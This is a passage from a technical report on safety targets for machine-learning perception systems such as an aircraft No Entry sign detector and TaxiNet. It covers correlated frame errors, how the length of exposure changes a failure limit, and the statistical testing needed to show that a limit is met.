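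The effective number of independent frames describes the precision of averages, and it can be misleading when the failure is a rare combination of misses. Treating the 12 correlated frames as six independent ones, with four or more misses counted as a failure, gives q = 1.3 × 10⁻³, while the beta-binomial result is six times higher.

Satellite navigation defines the number of effectively independent samples in a way that better suits its purposes. An aircraft's receiver can check its position by comparing signals from more satellites than it needs, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Regulators limit the probability of a dangerously wrong position over an hour or an approach, but the receiver checks its position at each moment. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* connects the two by simulating position errors that change gradually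 over one hour. Dividing the risk over the hour by the risk at a single moment gives the number of effectively independent samples, which determines the receiver's risk limit for each sample. *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity Over Time in Advanced RAIM* does the same for false alerts, which also become more likely with repeated tests.

If an hour contained 50 effective samples, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would become 2 × 10⁻⁹ per sample, about 700 times the limit obtained by dividing by 36,000 frames. Underestimating the number of effective samples is dangerous because it makes the per-sample limit too lenient. According to *Sample Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, the standard algorithm gives each moment the entire risk limit for an approach, which amounts to assuming a single effective sample. That is accurate only if the errors hardly change during the approach.

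Correlation makes failure less likely in navigation but more likely in the sign detector. One dangerous moment is enough for a navigation failure, so having fewer independent samples leaves fewer chances to fail. The sign detector fails only when several frames go wrong together, which is more likely when the frames are correlated. An engineer who used the navigation formula for the sign detector would therefore wrongly count correlation as a benefit.

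### From confusion matrices to closed-loop failures

When a network steers a vehicle, its errors change the images it receives next, an effect that all of these calculations ignore. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this effect for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The paper counts it as a failure if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

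They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They sorted the true positions into five classes and the headings into three, then counted how often TaxiNet reported each class for each true class across 11,108 images. This table of counts is called a *confusion matrix*. Of 7,035 images taken while the aircraft was heading straight, for example, TaxiNet classified 4,748 correctly (67.5%) and reported a heading to the left in 2,139 (30.4%). They combined these shares with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*, then calculated the exact probability of failure within a given number of steps by following every possible sequence of events. The calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds.

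A failure within two steps shows how the calculation works. An aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. If TaxiNet wrongly reports that it is heading left, the controller usually turns it right, and it drifts to the right of the line. A second right turn would take it past the heading limit, but that normally requires a second false report of "left". The probability of such a report in the matrix is only 10.7% when the aircraft is heading right. With the published probabilities for position and heading, the aircraft exceeds the limit within two steps in about 1% of cases.

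This figure assumes that the network's second output depends only on the aircraft's new position and heading. If glare caused the first error and is still there, the network may well repeat it. If it always did, the probability would rise to about 9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the distribution of inputs stays fixed and the test images are independent draws from it.

The same weakness affects a safeguard in their model. A run-time check rejects 17.9% of images as unreliable. After each rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after a set number of consecutive rejections, which is ten in their published code. Taking another image a moment later helps little if the scene has not changed. If the images were independent, the probability of ten consecutive rejections would be 0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸. If each rejection had an 80% chance of being followed by another,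 the probability would be 2.4%.

Model checking can represent persistent errors if the state also records whether the last report was wrong. Developers then have to count pairs of consecutive errors in real sequences, because a confusion matrix of single images does not contain those counts.

### What tracking can and cannot repair

A tracker keeps tracking an object through frames in which the detector misses it, and it does this better if its model allows for persistent misses. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a distant car, probably a dark one that reflected little laser light, that a lidar detector lost for three frames and then found again. Before the gap, the tracker's estimated probability that the car existed was 99.9%. If misses were independent with a probability of 0.05 per frame, the probability of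 three in a row would be 0.05³ = 0.000125, and the tracker should lower its estimate to 11%.

Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which changes over time as a Markov chain. If the long-run miss rate is the same and the state's tendency to persist halves with each frame, the first miss has a probability of 0.025, but each further miss in a row has a probability of 0.525. Three misses in a row then have a probability of about 0.007, and the tracker still assigns a probability of about 87% to the car being there.

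The measured benefit was small. On ten recordings with 281 vehicles, this change raised a standard tracking score by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the detector, while modelling persistent false detections raised it by 5 to 14 points. The score combines misses, false detections and confused identities. Motro and Ghosh note that a tracker cannot fix a miss; it can only handle an object sensibly while the detector does not see it.

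Dependence between frames affects calculations of how often a tracker loses an object as much as it affects the confirmation rule. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that if a network misses the runway in 10% of frames, a tracker that drops it after ten consecutive misses has a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of losing it during five minutes. They assume independent frames for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would include correlations. With s = 0.5, the probability would be about 0.16, a million times higher.

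Filtering has a similar limit. A Kalman filter smooths a series of measurements by combining each one with a prediction of how the aircraft is moving, and its usual form assumes that measurement errors are independent over time. Averaging 12 independent errors reduces the typical error by a factor of about 3.5. But if an error persists for three seconds, averaging over two seconds removes little of it. The Kalman filter greatly reduced the noise in simulations by Balduzzi and colleagues, but the simulated errors were independent from frame to frame, so the results probably overstate the benefit.

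In their flight tests in Florida, tracking helped with some failures but not others. On one approach, the system lost the runway during aggressive manoeuvring, and the filter extrapolated the aircraft's position until the detector found the runway again. On another, with several runways in view, the system never locked on to the right one, so the filter had no track to extend. The system recognised this failure and gave no guidance. On a third, it locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.

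For the No Entry detector, a tracker could keep track of a sign that the network detected clearly before a shadow or reflection interrupted the view. It could not help with a sign that low sun hides from 85 metres onwards, because the network would never have detected it.

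## How the length of exposure changes the target

The No Entry alert is allowed to fail on one approach in 5,000, and an airliner that passes two signs per flight can make that many approaches in three or four years. A q that looks strict over one flight looks lenient over the life of an aircraft, so engineers have to convert the limit whenever the exposure changes.

### From one approach to a fleet's lifetime

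If m encounters are independent and each fails with probability q, all of them succeed with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If q is the probability of a missing alert on one approach, the probability of at least one missing alert in m approaches is close to mq as long as mq is well below 1. For 100 approaches at q = 2 × 10⁻⁴, the exact value is 1.98% and mq is 2%. For larger m, engineers can use 1 − e^(−mq), which is accurate whenever q is small. After 5,000 approaches at the same q, mq equals 1, but the probability of at least one missing alert is about 63%.

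The product mq is the expected number of failures, so it can exceed 1. Unlike the formula above, it stays correct when encounters depend on each other. Suppose the network always misses one sign in 5,000 and never misses the others. An aircraft that passes the same two signs on every flight has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of ever missing an alert, but if the network misses one of those two signs, the alert is missing on every flight.

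The table below uses a hypothetical fleet of 500 aircraft and q = 2 × 10⁻⁴. Each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, in four-hour flights with two signs per flight.

| Exposure | Approaches | Expected missing alerts | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| One flight | 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One aircraft, one year | 1,500 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
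| One aircraft, 20 years | 30,000 | 6 | 0.998 |
| The fleet, 20 years | 15 million | 3,000 | Practically 1 |

Engineers can convert the expected number of failed approaches from one row to another by multiplication alone, because each failed approach counts as one event. To convert between per-frame and per-approach failure probabilities, they need the binomial formula or one of the models for dependent frames.

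Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, goes directly from a single output to a flight hour. For a network that produces N outputs an hour, each wrong with probability p, the thesis gives three formulas:

- if one wrong output causes a failure, the hourly probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
- if k consecutive wrong outputs cause it, the probability is (N/k) · pᵏ
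- if a set number of wrong outputs within a time window causes it, the probability is about N · P, where P is the binomial probability for one window

Dalla Corte offers these as a starting point for later work, because they assume independent errors. The formula for consecutive errors also gives too low a result, because it divides the hour into separate blocks of k outputs, although a run of errors can begin at any output. At 10 outputs a second, with p = 0.01 and k = 3, it gives 0.012 per hour, while counting every starting point gives 0.036.

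The formula for time windows suits a system that is at risk in every frame. The sign detector is at risk only when the aircraft approaches a sign, which happens on average once in two flight hours. At p = 0.1, P is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour. With N = 36,000, the formula would instead predict 1.8 failures an hour.

Failure rates from simulations depend just as much on the number of encounters per hour. In *Failure rates per time for autonomous driving safety assessment from CARLA simulation*, Häring, Sandela and colleagues (2024) calculated hourly failure rates for an object detector in a driving simulator, varying rain, fog and the time of day. They call the rates "consistent but rather high". Simulator users choose how many cars and pedestrians appear, so engineers have to rescale such a rate to the frequency of encounters on real roads before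 comparing it with a limit.

### Dividing by the length of a flight

In aviation, a failure's average probability per flight hour is its probability per flight divided by the average flight length. If a hidden failure can last for several flights, engineers average the probability over those flights before dividing, according to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 revision of its guidance for large aeroplanes.

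According to MathPages, regulators divide by flight length because they want to limit deaths per passenger mile. Large airliners all cruise at about 500 miles per hour, so the miles they fly are roughly proportional to the hours. Dividing by flight length lets regulators apply the same limit to an aircraft that makes one-hour flights and one that makes ten-hour flights.

Averaging the failure probability over the hours of a flight works less well for a function that matters only on the ground, since a longer cruise does not make taxiing safer. On four-hour flights, an alert that fails with a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ per flight just meets the limit for a minor failure, which is 10⁻³ per flight hour. On eight-hour flights, it could fail twice as often per flight and still comply.

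The FAA therefore makes an exception for failures that matter only in certain phases of a flight. Engineers apply the limit per flight, and they convert the probability of failure per flight to an hourly figure by dividing it by one hour, however long the flight is. The alert in the example would then count as 4 × 10⁻³ per flight hour, four times the limit. MathPages, working from a draft of the guidance, rejects such an exception because the calculation already lets failure rates vary between phases. But that provision affects only the probability of a failure on a given flight, not the number of hours to divide by, which the 2024 text sets at one.

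For the sign detector, the most natural exposure is one approach or one taxi operation. Either one excludes the hours in the air when the detector has nothing to detect.

### Two signs and four hours

Pai halves the detector's budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, citing averages of two signs and four hours per flight. The paper labels the result, 2 × 10⁻⁴, "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in another.

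Dividing failures per flight by signs per flight gives failures per sign, so 2 × 10⁻⁴ is the limit for one approach. The calculation does not use the four hours. The limit is the same per taxi operation if the aircraft passes one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back, but it is not the same per flight, because a detector that failed with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on each of two approaches would fail with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

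The FAA's exception gives the same number. The system limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour becomes 10⁻³ per flight, and the detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the two signs per flight. The exception comes from the guidance for large aeroplanes, while Pai takes the hourly limit from the guidance for smaller ones. Averaging over the whole flight would instead multiply the system limit by four hours and raise the permitted q to 8 × 10⁻⁴.

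In the original assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues may not have divided the failure budget for a flight by the number of signs. Their per-frame limit of 0.19 matches the result of applying the whole budget to one approach, although this could be a coincidence. With two signs per flight, the detector would use twice its budget.

| Interpretation | Permitted q per approach | Highest p, six detections required |
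|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, two signs | 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ per approach | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.138 |
| System limit averaged over a four-hour flight | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.154 |

The permitted q varies by a factor of eight between these interpretations, but p varies by less than 40%.

### Short flights and the seventh root

With Pai's confirmation rule, q is roughly proportional to p⁷, so the permitted p is roughly proportional to the seventh root of q. Suppose a regulator fixes the limit per flight hour and does not allow the exception for taxiing. If q is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach and the aircraft approaches two signs per four-hour flight, the limit is 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour. If an airline uses the same aircraft for one-hour flights, it makes four times as many approaches per flight hour, and the permitted q falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The seventh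 root of 4 is about 1.22, so the permitted p falls only from 0.124 to about 0.10.

The seventh root applies only if misses are independent across the frames of an approach. If the network misses either all the frames or none, q equals p, and p must fall fourfold. Even a modest correlation between misses removes most of the benefit.

| Flight length | Permitted q | Highest p, independent frames | Highest p, beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | Highest p, all hits or all misses |
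|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.100 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| 2 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 | 0.0048 | 0.0001 |
| 4 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 8 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.138 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

For one-hour flights, the highest permitted p no longer exceeds the miss rate of 0.1 that Pai allows in testing, even if frames are independent.

The number of signs has the same effect as the length of a flight, and the FAA's exception does not remove this effect. At an airport where an aircraft passes six signs per flight instead of two, the permitted q is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the highest p for independent frames is 0.104.

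### Degradation that nobody notices

So far, the detector has been in the same condition on every approach. A camera lens can also become soiled and stay that way until someone inspects it. Suppose that this happens at a constant rate r per flight hour and that technicians inspect and clean the lens every t hours. At s hours after an inspection, the lens is soiled with a probability of about rs. This probability rises steadily from 0 to rt, so the average share of time with a soiled lens is about

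rt/2

The approximation holds while rt is small. The average encounter failure probability is then

q = (1 − rt/2) · q(clean) + (rt/2) · q(soiled)

The inspection interval is now part of the target. The FAA uses "exposure time" specifically for this interval, which runs from when an item is known to work until it is next known to work.

As an invented example, suppose the lens becomes soiled once in 10,000 flight hours on average. With a clean lens, p is 0.1, and frames are independent whether the lens is clean or soiled.

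| Inspection interval | Share of time with a soiled lens | q if soiling raises p to 0.3 | q if soiling raises p to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (every flight) | 0.0002 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 hours | 0.0025 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 hours | 0.005 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 500 hours | 0.025 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.7 × 10⁻³ |

If soiling raises p to 0.3, the system meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with inspections up to about 78 hours apart. If soiling raises p to 0.5, technicians have to inspect the lens after every flight. Better training on clean images would not make up for infrequent inspections. Even a network that never missed a sign through a clean lens would exceed the limit fivefold if inspections were 500 hours apart and soiling raised p to 0.3.

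The average also understates the risk on flights just before an inspection, when the probability of a soiled lens is rt, twice the average. The FAA uses this higher value in its worked examples of hidden failures that become dangerous in combination with another failure. One example has a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and an inspection interval of 1,000 hours, which gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. If a hidden failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the FAA can make the inspection mandatory, so an airline cannot lengthen the interval just to save money.

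Even if two camera lenses become soiled independently, multiplying their averages underestimates the share of time in which both are soiled. The product is (rt)²/4, but MathPages shows that the correct average for two hidden failures with the same inspection interval is (rt)²/3, a third higher. A second camera therefore helps less than the product suggests, because both lenses are most likely to be soiled shortly before the inspection. Inspecting them alternately would reduce this effect, but the calculation would still be wrong if mud or de-icing fluid hit both at once.

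### Nine thousand hours on the motorway

A car meets hazards far more often than an aircraft meets No Entry signs. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study by City, University of London and Intel, calculates how the probability of a severe accident grows over 9,100 hours of driving, or more than a million kilometres.

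The model is a continuous-time Markov chain that stops if an accident occurs. The car is in normal conditions until a hazard occurs, which it either recognises or overlooks. An overlooked hazard may lead to an accident, pass without consequences or be recognised late, in which case an accident is still possible.

Popov and colleagues estimate how often hazards occur from the HighD recordings of German motorways, limited to speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. They count a hazard when the car could hit the vehicle ahead within five seconds under pessimistic assumptions about braking and acceleration. On average, a hazard lasts about 4 seconds and the next begins 18 seconds after it ends, which gives about 160 hazards an hour, or 1.5 million in 9,100 hours.

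| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Probability of an accident in 9,100 hours | Equivalent accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Almost 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | More than 30% | More than 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row does not follow from the others. Doubling the probability of overlooking a hazard from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ should roughly double the risk, to about 15%. A result above 30% requires more pessimistic values for the other parameters.

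The car in the first row, which overlooks one hazard in 10,000, would have about a fifth as many severe accidents as a human driver. This uses Popov and colleagues' benchmark for human drivers of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, which amounts to a probability of 8.7% over 9,100 hours. They nevertheless describe the car's safety as modest and say that it compares unfavourably with human drivers. That comparison uses the distance between fatal accidents, which are much rarer than severe ones. Stating the risk over a year of non-stop driving also makes it look larger, although the risk per hour is the same.

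The good result depends on an assumption that could not be taken from data, which is that only about one overlooked hazard in 4,000 to 9,000 leads to an accident. If it were one in 100, a car that overlooked one hazard in 10,000 would have about 1.5 accidents on average in 9,100 hours. The model also assumes that the probability of an accident does not depend on how long the car overlooks a hazard. This is why changing the average duration from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds had no visible effect, so the result is not evidence that long misses are harmless.

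Because the car meets so many hazards, small errors elsewhere in the car matter too. When Popov and colleagues assumed that one in a million correctly recognised hazards ends in an accident, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours rose above 80%. The car recognises almost all of the 1.5 million hazards it meets in that time, so these failures cause more than one accident on average, while overlooked hazards cause about 0.02. A target for the detector alone would not cover the accidents that follow correct recognition, which make up most of the risk.

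*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a similar approach for junctions. In one experiment with a perception failure probability of 10⁻³, the probability of a serious accident after 9,100 hours was 10⁻³, compared with more than 0.3 in the motorway model for the same failure probability and hours. The results differ because the models are based on different assumptions about how often hazards arise and how they end, so engineers cannot transfer a target from one kind of road to another using hours alone.

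All of these calculations assume that the probabilities stay constant for the whole exposure. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it becomes less plausible as the exposure gets longer.

### One driver's risk and the fleet's total

An hourly limit controls the risk to each person who uses a vehicle, but the number of accidents in a year also depends on how many vehicles there are. At the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a car driven for 300 hours a year accounts for 3 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. At the same hourly risk, a million such cars would cause about 30 deaths a year and ten million would cause about 300.

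Aviation's average probability of failure per flight hour is the fleet's failures divided by the fleet's hours, so the limit does not become stricter as a manufacturer sells more aircraft. This is fair to passengers, who face the same risk per hour in a common aircraft as in a rare one. But a manufacturer or regulator may also want to limit the total number of accidents, because those are what the public hears about.

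For the invented fleet of 500 aircraft, q = 2 × 10⁻⁴ means about 150 missing alerts a year. To expect no more than one a year, the manufacturer would need a q of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. If the network's misses were independent from frame to frame, the permitted p would fall only from 0.124 to 0.058. If the network instead missed either every frame of an approach or none, p would have to be 150 times lower.

Neither the hourly average nor the fleet total limits the risk at a particular airport. Every aircraft runs the same network, so if the network always misses the same signs, one in every 5,000, all 150 missing alerts occur at those signs. A crew based at an airport with such a sign would taxi past it on every flight without an alert, even though the fleet met its target. To protect that crew, engineers would have to set a limit for each airport as well as for the fleet.

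## Testing whether the target is met

Testers can estimate the No Entry detector's miss rate directly, because a network that misses one sign in ten will produce thousands of misses in a large test. Failed approaches should be much rarer, at no more than one in 5,000. To check that limit, testers collect enough approaches that a detector exceeding it would very probably fail at least once. They check hourly limits the same way, using hours instead of approaches.

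| Target | Limit | Smallest test, if the results are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame miss probability of the sign detector | True value 0.124, measured value 0.1 | 26,393 images that contain a sign |
| Encounter failure probability of the sign detector | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 15,000 approaches without a missing alert |
| Hazardous failures of a car's detector | 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 30 million hours without such a failure |

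### Measuring a miss rate of one in ten

The miss rate in a test can differ from p by chance. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability of a large difference. For n images that testers draw independently from the operating domain (n is the number of tests here, not the detection window), it reads

Pr(|measured rate − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where ε is the tolerance, the largest acceptable difference. If testers accept a probability d of exceeding it, they need

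n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2ε²)

Pai sets d to 10⁻³ and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The test then needs 7.60 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, testers can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at most 0.112. If frames are independent, q would then be about 10⁻⁴, half the limit.

Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and suggests using a normal approximation instead. With a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation needs only about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence, but the images still have to be independent.

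The bound also requires that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Training fits the network to the training images, so the calculation in this form cannot set the size of the training set, although Pai suggests using it that way. A team that tries 100 versions on one test set and keeps the best has a milder form of the same problem. It can correct for this by allowing each version only a hundredth of the error probability, which raises the required number of test images to about 42,400.

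### Fifteen thousand approaches without a failure

Hoeffding's bound is a poor tool for small probabilities. Measuring q to within 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence would take 380 million approaches. Testers need far fewer if they only want to know whether q is below a limit a. A detector exactly at the limit gets through n independent approaches without a failure with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. Setting this equal to d gives

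n = ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

At d = 5%, the number of approaches is about 3/a. For the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it is 14,978, rising to about 34,500 at d = 0.1%.

A good detector can easily fail this test. If q is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, the probability of at least one missing alert in 15,000 approaches is 53%. A longer test that allows a few failures can pass good detectors more often without passing bad ones more often.

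| Missing alerts allowed | Approaches needed (d = 5%) | Probability that a detector with q = 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 95% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, warn that deciding when to stop based on the failures seen so far biases the result. They also warn against reading the 5% as the probability that a passing detector is unsafe. Suppose one in five detectors submitted for testing meets the limit, and these pass half the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. Of every 100 detectors, 10 that meet the limit and 4 that exceed it pass, so 29% of the passing detectors exceed the limit.

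### What counts as one test

At 10 frames a second, a thousand frames of one drive cover 100 seconds. If misses persist for about three seconds, like the errors of the runway network, those frames provide about as much evidence as 33 independent ones. At 99.9% confidence, the tolerance from Hoeffding's inequality then grows from 0.06 to 0.34. If the cause of the misses lasts for the whole drive, as rain or a dirty lens might, the drive counts as only one test.

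Counting each recorded sequence once is safer because testers don't have to estimate how long misses persist. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with fixed limits, so testers can treat the share of frames missed in one approach as one result. With Pai's tolerance, they then need 26,393 approaches, or about 317,000 frames. If they trusted an estimated correlation of 0.1 between frames, about 4,600 approaches might be enough. But if the real correlation were higher, they could approve an unsafe detector, whereas counting sequences at worst wastes some test data. Keeping sequences whole also keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set.

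In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) make a similar choice for a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's plan. They count each decision by the monitor as one test, rather than each camera or lidar sample. They add that these tests are still only approximately independent, since one decision may be related to the next.

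Separate recordings can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the alert always fails at one sign in 5,000 and nowhere else, which puts q exactly at the limit. If testers record 15,000 approaches at only 100 different signs, the probability that none of the 100 is a problem sign is 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or 98%, so a detector that should pass only 5% of the time almost always passes. If particular signs cause the failures, the independent unit is the sign, and the test needs about 15,000 different signs.

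### Testing in proportion to use

Even independent tests give a wrong estimate of p if their mix of conditions doesn't match the mix in service. An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input is expected in service. Berk and colleagues use a simple profile for a region with sun 65% of the time, rain 15%, cloud 15% and snow 5%, and divide the test driving in the same proportions. A test that followed the profile of the invented airport A would understate p at airport B by a factor of three.

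Dong and colleagues combine an operational profile with tests of how a network responds to small changes in its input. One of their case studies is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a wave tank, where its detector has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The method has four steps:

- a second network compresses each collected image into eight numbers
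- a statistical estimate of how densely the images lie in this compressed space gives each one a weight, with higher weights for more common views
- for a random selection of images, the method makes many slightly altered copies and counts how many the detector misclassifies
- the weighted average of these shares is the estimated probability of misclassifying a random input

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. The most important for a safety target is that the collected data contains each kind of image in the same proportion as in service. They concede that this may be false, because developers usually collect training images evenly across categories.

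If the assumption is true, however, giving common views higher weights counts their frequency twice, because they already make up most of a random selection. If Airport A's four kinds of view took up equal parts of the compressed space, the method would estimate a miss probability of about 0.01 instead of 0.10, because low sun and hidden signs would contribute almost nothing to the average. The weights are correct only if the images cover all conditions evenly.

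The method also examines only inputs close to images someone has collected. The version for simple data covers the whole input space, but in regions without labelled examples it takes the "correct" answer from a vote of the network's own outputs. A network that consistently misses an object in such a region would count as correct.

The underwater case has no numerical limit to compare with the estimate. Dong and colleagues would derive one from performance data for human divers and remote operators, but they note that these data may be lacking.

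### Using what engineers already know

If a detector has done well in simulation and passed careful reviews, there is already some evidence in its favour before the final test. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a *prior*, a probability distribution for q before the test. But a complete prior is difficult to justify, and it strongly affects the result when the test produces few or no failures.

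Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor has a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal g, which is stricter than the limit a. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the limit is met is at least

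θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − a)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior places all good detectors exactly at g and all bad ones just above a, where they are hardest to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, with human drivers' 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile as the limit and a goal 100 times stricter. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. For the No Entry detector, with a goal of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives these numbers:

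| Confidence in the goal before the test | Approaches without a failure for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,150 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 10% | 28,600 |

The saving in the first row comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The No Entry detector has no such backup, so 90% confidence would be hard to defend. The method also assumes that tests are independent and have a constant failure probability, and no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than g. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by adding an unknown probability that one failure follows another.

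Retraining the detector can add more test miles than expected. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The assessor's strong confidence that the goal was met applied only to the first version, and believing that the second is "probably no worse" gives much weaker support.

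A failure during the test can have an even larger effect. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who has set a minimum for the combined probability of false alarms and misses, but not for each separately. If the log records which type of error occurred, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. This is because the assessor's beliefs allow that good detectors may never make that type of error, in which case the failure proves that the detector is bad. If the log records only that something failed, a finite number of further successes can restore confidence. Less information leads to a more favourable conclusion, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerous. An assessor can avoid the total loss of confidence by justifying a minimum probability for each type of error before the test.

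They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy vehicles in stages. Safe operation at each stage supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, so exposure increases as evidence accumulates.

### A proposed certificate for 10⁻⁹

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage certificate for high-risk AI systems. A public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. Developers then test the system against both. Fixing the limit before testing prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result.

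One example is a car's emergency braking system, with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, borrowed from aviation. The tool RoMA alters an image many times, for instance by adding glare, scratches or sensor noise. It records the network's confidence in the strongest wrong answer for each altered copy and checks whether these values follow a normal distribution. It then uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extension averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system receives its certificate if the final figure is at most 10⁻⁹.

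That figure is a probability per altered image, while the limit is a rate per hour. At 10 frames a second, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per frame corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, or 36,000 times the limit. The true hazard rate could be far lower than this, because a single wrong frame rarely causes a crash. Levy and Perl weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, but they do not account for how many frames the system processes per hour or how many wrong frames would cause a failure. The comparison therefore does not show whether the braking system meets its limit.

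The sample size is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate it in advance for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, it is

ln(200) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 84,000 years. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion images without an error. Testing that many artificially altered copies is feasible, but copies of the same photograph are not independent traffic scenes.

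RoMA itself needs fewer copies of each image because it extrapolates from the normal distribution. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 10,000 copies rarely reaches four, so a check on the sample provides little evidence about the part of the distribution that matters. Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact results for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates were less than 1% off, but an error of even 0.01 percentage points would be 100,000 times the limit.

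The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A network that missed 10% of pedestrians in unaltered images could still receive a certificate if its correct answers were stable. The certificate would describe the network's robustness to disturbances, so developers would have to measure its miss probability separately. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work.

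### When the limit is too low to test

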